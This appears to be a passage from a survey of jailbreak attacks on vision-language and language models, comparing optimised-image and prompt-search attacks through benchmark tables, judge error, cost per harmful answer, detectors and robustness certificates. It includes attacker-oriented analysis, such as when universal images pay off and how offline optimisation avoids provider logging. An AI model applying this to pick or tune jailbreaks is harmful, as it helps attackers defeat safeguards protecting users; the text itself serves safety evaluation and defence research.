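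None of these studies compares the two aims directly. A fair test would optimise one set of images to change the model's description and another to produce harmful compliance, using the same surrogates, limit on pixel changes and closed targets for both.

Misperception could still contribute to a jailbreak. Shayegani and colleagues combined disguised pictures with vague questions, and this attack might also work on a closed model if the hidden subject transferred. A misperceived image can also harm an honest user whose assistant relies on it, for example if the assistant reads a warning sign as something else.

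## Comparing the two kinds of attack on equal terms

Most of the success rates quoted so far come from different models, requests and judges, so comparing them doesn't show whether gradient-based or black-box attacks are stronger. What counts as "stronger" also depends on the attack's purpose. For someone who runs one open model, the best attack is the one that succeeds most often on that model. Someone who wants answers from several commercial chatbots needs an attack that works on all of them, and may care more about its cost or whether a filter will catch it. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of queries and the time an attack takes as measures, alongside success rate and toxicity.

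### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The judge that needs the least compute is a program that searches the reply for a list of refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. It always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it can count a reply that opens with "Sure" and continues with nonsense as a success, and it counts a reply that apologises and then supplies the instructions as a refusal. Phrase lists therefore favour attacks that optimise for an agreeing opening, such as GCG.

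Qi and colleagues measured toxicity with two classifiers, which largely agreed. According to both, the adversarial image with no limit on its pixel changes roughly doubled the toxic share of MiniGPT-4's continuations. But toxicity classifiers score how offensive a text is, so they may rate an insult of no practical use higher than a politely worded guide to fraud. In the same study, the optimised text made continuations more toxic but reduced compliance with requests about violence and crime by more than half.

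Human readers can recognise a useless answer, but they are slow and may not know whether a plausible recipe would work. They may also rate an attack too generously if they expect it to succeed. Blind rating, as in Van Doren and Ford's study, avoids this bias.

Large studies often use a language model as the judge. Suppose it misses a fraction $m$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others. An attack with a true success rate of $t$ will then appear to have a rate of

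$$\text{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - m)\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

In the PAIR study, Llama Guard missed 47% of successful attacks and counted 7% of failed ones as successes. At those error rates, attacks with true success rates of 80% and 40% would score about 44% and 25%. The better attack still comes first, but only because the calculation uses the same error rates for both. If the judge makes more mistakes on the replies that one attack tends to produce, the weaker attack can score higher.

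### Six attacks on six models

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested six attacks on six open vision-language models, using the same 200 HarmBench requests throughout. GPT-4 and HarmBench's classifier each judged the replies. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the attacks and two baselines. All columns except the last use HarmBench's classifier.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen-VL | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 7B | MiniGPT-4 13B | Average | Average (GPT-4) |
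|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 29.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 29.2 |
| Blank image | 59.0 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 60.5 | 73.5 | 39.9 | 44.5 |
| FigStep | 50.5 | 26.5 | 42.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 25.1 | 51.7 |
| Hades | 42.5 | 32.5 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 33.5 | 26.4 | 54.1 |
| Qi and colleagues' method, no limit | 48.5 | 33.5 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
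| ImgJP | 57.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 | 43.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 42.1 | 46.1 |

Which kind of attack scores higher depends on the judge. FigStep and Hades, which put the subject of the request in the image in a form people can recognise, beat the optimised images when GPT-4 is the judge but do much worse when HarmBench's classifier is. FigStep's average drops from 51.7% to 25.1%, while the average for ImgJP, which uses optimised images, drops only from 46.1% to 42.1%.

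Weng and colleagues suspect that the models often described the picture's harmful content without answering the request. GPT-4 received only the reply, with instructions to flag anything unsafe, so it could count such a description as a successful attack.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate methods that use gradients from those that don't. Weng and colleagues group Hades with the readable images, but it also adds a perturbation found by optimisation. Most of the optimised images were tested on models other than the ones used to make them. For Qi and colleagues' method, Weng and colleagues used MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate for the other models, and InstructBLIP as the surrogate for MiniGPT-4. The low figures on Qwen-VL are therefore failures of transfer, and an attacker with access to Qwen-VL's parameters might have done much better.

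A low figure can also mean that the model didn't understand the task. MiniGPT-4 took FigStep for a request to draw a picture and replied that it couldn't generate images, while InstructBLIP just repeated the words it saw. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, deal with this by reporting a second rate that leaves out misunderstood inputs:

$$\text{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

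If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests and the model misreads 40, the ordinary success rate is 30%, and the conditional rate, which counts only the 60 requests the model read correctly, is 50%. An attacker would get the ordinary rate today, but the conditional rate better indicates what might happen if the model learned to read images better and its safety training stayed the same.

### What the model does without an attack

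Only ImgJP had a higher average in the table than the blank image, by 2.2 percentage points, according to HarmBench's classifier. Optimised images therefore appear to beat FigStep and Hades largely because some models answer harmful requests when any picture is attached. ImgJP beat the blank image on only two of the six models. It did worse than the blank image on both versions of MiniGPT-4, even though the researchers had optimised it on those models.

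The effects on individual models were sometimes much larger than the averages. On InstructBLIP, both optimised images in the table added more than 30 points to the blank-image rate. On Qwen-VL, FigStep added 37.5 points. Each kind of attack clearly worked on one model where the other had little effect.

A high baseline also limits how much an attack can add. MiniGPT-4 13B already gave harmful replies to 73.5% of requests with a blank image, which leaves at most 26.5 points. One way to allow for this is to ask what share of the remaining failures the attack turned into successes. With a baseline rate of $b$ and an attack rate of $a$, that share is

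$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

In Qi and colleagues' main test, the image with no limit was almost as effective for violence and crime as for identity attacks when measured by the formula, closing 68% of the gap compared with 71%. The difference looks much larger in points added to the baseline, which were 33.9 for violence and crime and 52.3 for identity attacks.

Text attacks on vision-language models need an image baseline too. *Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) tested AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve jailbreak prompts. With a random-noise image attached, AutoDAN's success rate against InstructBLIP was 55.9 percentage points higher than against the plain language model InstructBLIP was built from. For MiniGPT-4, the same comparison showed almost no difference. If the paper had reported only the final rate of 84.5% against InstructBLIP, the text prompts would have seemed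 responsible for all of the attack's success.

### Four text attacks on one model

Lyu and colleagues compared text attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a text-only model from 2023, using 200 HarmBench requests. The second row shows the same model after their training on harmful passages inserted into refusals. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
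| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| After further training | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On the original model, GCG succeeded on 69 requests and PAIR on 15, so access to the gradients helped considerably. After the training, GCG succeeded on 5 and PAIR on 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training included no GCG suffixes or PAIR prompts, so earlier exposure to these attacks doesn't explain the result.

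The gap also depends on the target model. In Chao and colleagues' test, PAIR reached an 88% success rate on Vicuna, so a gradient-based attack could have done at most 12 points better. Llama-2-7B-Chat is unusually resistant to persuasion by another model, so comparisons on it favour gradient-based attacks.

### Benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

Later benchmarks cover more models but compare the two kinds of attack less directly. *JailBreakV* (2024) tests whether jailbreaks for text-only models also work on vision-language models. According to *JailDAM* (2025), *JailBreakV* contains 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 image-based inputs, based on 2,000 harmful requests. An overall average would therefore give text attacks more than twice the weight of image attacks, so separate success rates for each kind are more useful.

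Wang and colleagues built *MMJailBench* to study the parts of a readable attack separately. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of relevant picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, as typed text or as words in an image. They sent the resulting 16,320 inputs to 16 models. GPT-5 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

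The attacks' average success rate ranged from 2.17% on GPT-5 to 78.38% on GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 judged its own replies, but it would have had to overlook a great many harmful ones to account for a gap that large. The framing of the request affected the results most. Relevant pictures made compliance more likely, especially pictures of credentials or authorisation documents, but moving the instruction into the image didn't consistently raise the success rate.

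The benchmark has no gradient-based attacks, so its results don't show which kind of attack works better on these newer models. It does set a demanding baseline for future work on optimised images, because an optimised image that beats a plain request may still do worse than the same request framed differently, which takes very little effort to try.

### Cost per harmful answer

A universal image takes a long time to make, but an attacker can reuse it. PAIR and TAP need little preparation, but they search again for every request. If preparation takes time $F$, each request takes a further time $c$, and a fraction $p$ of $n$ requests succeed, then the average time per harmful answer is

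$$\frac{F + nc}{np}$$

Suppose an adversarial image takes six hours to make and then ten seconds per request, while a black-box prompt search takes five minutes per request. Both succeed 70% of the time. For a single request, the image takes an average of about 8.6 hours per harmful answer, and the search takes about seven minutes. For 1,000 requests, the image's average falls to 45 seconds per harmful answer, while the search's stays at about seven minutes. The image takes less total time after about 75 requests.

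An attack loses this advantage if it is optimised separately for each request, like the images in *Mosaic* or a GCG suffix made for one request. A universal suffix keeps it.

Besides time on a graphics card, the two attacks differ in how much they expose the attacker. A black-box prompt search against a commercial chatbot sends every failed attempt to the company, which can log them and close the account. An attacker who optimises an image on their own computer reveals nothing to the company until the image is ready. This advantage matters only if the image works on the company's model, and the evidence for such transfer is weak.

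### Detecting strange pixels and readable requests

Optimised inputs look easier to detect. The gibberish in a GCG suffix is very improbable as ordinary text, so a perplexity filter can flag it, but a fluent role-play prompt would pass. Optimised pixel patterns are also unlike those in most photographs, while FigStep's image is just words on a plain background.

Weng and colleagues found that this difference matters for some detectors and not for others. In their tests, JailGuard rotated the image at random and compared the model's replies, on the assumption that jailbreaks are fragile and rotation would make the replies vary. It had no clear advantage against either kind of attack: averaged over the six models, it caught 51% to 62% of the three attacks with readable content and 54% to 62% of the optimised images.

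Other defences target one kind of attack. CIDER removes noise from the image and checks whether the image's similarity to the request changes. It reduced average success rates for optimised images to between 2.7% and 12.0%. AdaShield adds a defensive prompt, and its stronger version reduced the rates for FigStep, Hades and a third attack with readable content to between 0.9% and 2.8%. Researchers tested CIDER only on optimised images and AdaShield only on readable ones, so a company would probably need both. CIDER also made all six models worse at ordinary tasks; for example, LLaVA-1.5's score on a general test of visual ability fell from 30.6% to 19.1%.

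A detector that looks for anything unusual will also flag harmless inputs it hasn't seen before. *JailDAM* learns what ordinary inputs look like and treats anything different as suspicious. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested JailDAM with unfamiliar harmless data, including questions about medical images. The share of flagged inputs that were attacks fell from 94.9% to 56.9%.

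The same study proposes a detector that learns from both harmful and harmless examples. It reads the model's activations at the last token of the input, in one of the middle layers, and a small network condenses them into a list of 256 numbers, $z$. One version of the detector then calculates

$$s = \lVert z - z^{\text{harmless}}_{(50)} \rVert - \lVert z - z^{\text{harmful}}_{(50)} \rVert$$

where the two terms are the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest harmful one. A high score means that the input lies closer to the known attacks, and the detector can stop it before the model writes a word.

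This version caught 94.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10.1% of harmless inputs at its best layer on LLaVA-1.6. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B it caught 96.1% and wrongly flagged 17.8%. The test was harder than most because the researchers trained the detector on two families of attack from *JailBreakV* and held back a third for testing. The detector needed five to ten examples of conversations that gradually became harmful over several turns before it could catch them.

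These rates cover a mixture of attacks, so they don't show whether optimised images are easier to detect from the activations than readable requests. The false alarms would also be a serious problem in practice. Half the inputs in the test were attacks, but if only one in 1,000 were, fewer than one in 100 of the inputs the LLaVA detector flagged would be attacks. A company could choose a stricter threshold, as the researchers suggest, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

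A comparison should also count detection and attack success separately. The researchers found that Qwen2.5-VL usually refused requests accompanied by Qi and colleagues' images, whether or not JailGuard had altered the image. Because the replies didn't vary, JailGuard let these inputs through, and the test counted each one as a missed attack even though the model hadn't given a harmful answer.

### Why a failed attack does not show that a model is safe

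Safety depends on the best attack available, and an experiment tries only a few. For a given set of requests, judge and attacker's budget, a model's vulnerability is

$$V = \max_{a} \; \text{ASR}(a)$$

where $a$ runs over every attack within the budget, including those that nobody has invented yet. The highest rate in an experiment is therefore only a lower bound on $V$, apart from errors by the judge and chance variation.

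In Weng and colleagues' data, optimised images succeeded against Qwen-VL at most 13% of the time. Someone who tested it only with those images might have called it robust, but FigStep succeeded 42% of the time. Someone who tested the smaller MiniGPT-4 only with FigStep would have seen a 6% success rate, although that model answered 60.5% of the requests when they were paired with a blank image.

Li and colleagues found a similar reversal between models. Of the three they attacked, LLaVA was the most vulnerable to optimised images, with a rate of 58.4%, and the least vulnerable to AutoDAN's text, at 9.4%. These two rates aren't comparable, because the image test counted toxic continuations and the text test counted replies without a refusal phrase. But each test applied the same standard to all three models, so their rankings can be compared.

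An average success rate also doesn't show how many harmful aims succeeded at least once, which is what matters to an attacker who can try every version of a request. GPT-5's 2.17% in *MMJailBench* comes to about 354 harmful replies. Each of the 272 aims appeared in 60 versions, so those replies could cover as few as six aims or all 272.

AutoDAN failed on all 200 requests after Lyu and colleagues' training, but if the requests were a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to AutoDAN, and a stronger attack could succeed more often. Carlini and colleagues' brute-force test showed that respected attacks can miss solutions known to exist, and Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defence can succeed where standard ones almost always fail.

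Li and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with a certificate, a guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an image can make the reply toxic. They generate variations of an image, measure how confidently a classifier calls the model's replies non-toxic, and average the result:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \cdot \text{average of } \max\left(p_{\text{non-toxic}} - p_{\text{toxic}}, \, 0\right)$$

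The guarantee holds when the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes is below $R$. The researchers could apply it to closed models because it requires only the model's replies. GPT-4V scored 1.206 out of a possible 1.253.

That score is close to perfect, but it covers only very small changes to the image. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 1.253 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel image would move each value by about 0.003, less than one of the 256 brightness levels. Qi and colleagues' most tightly limited attack could move each value by 16 levels. The score is also an average over prompts, so it can be high even if some prompts have almost no margin.
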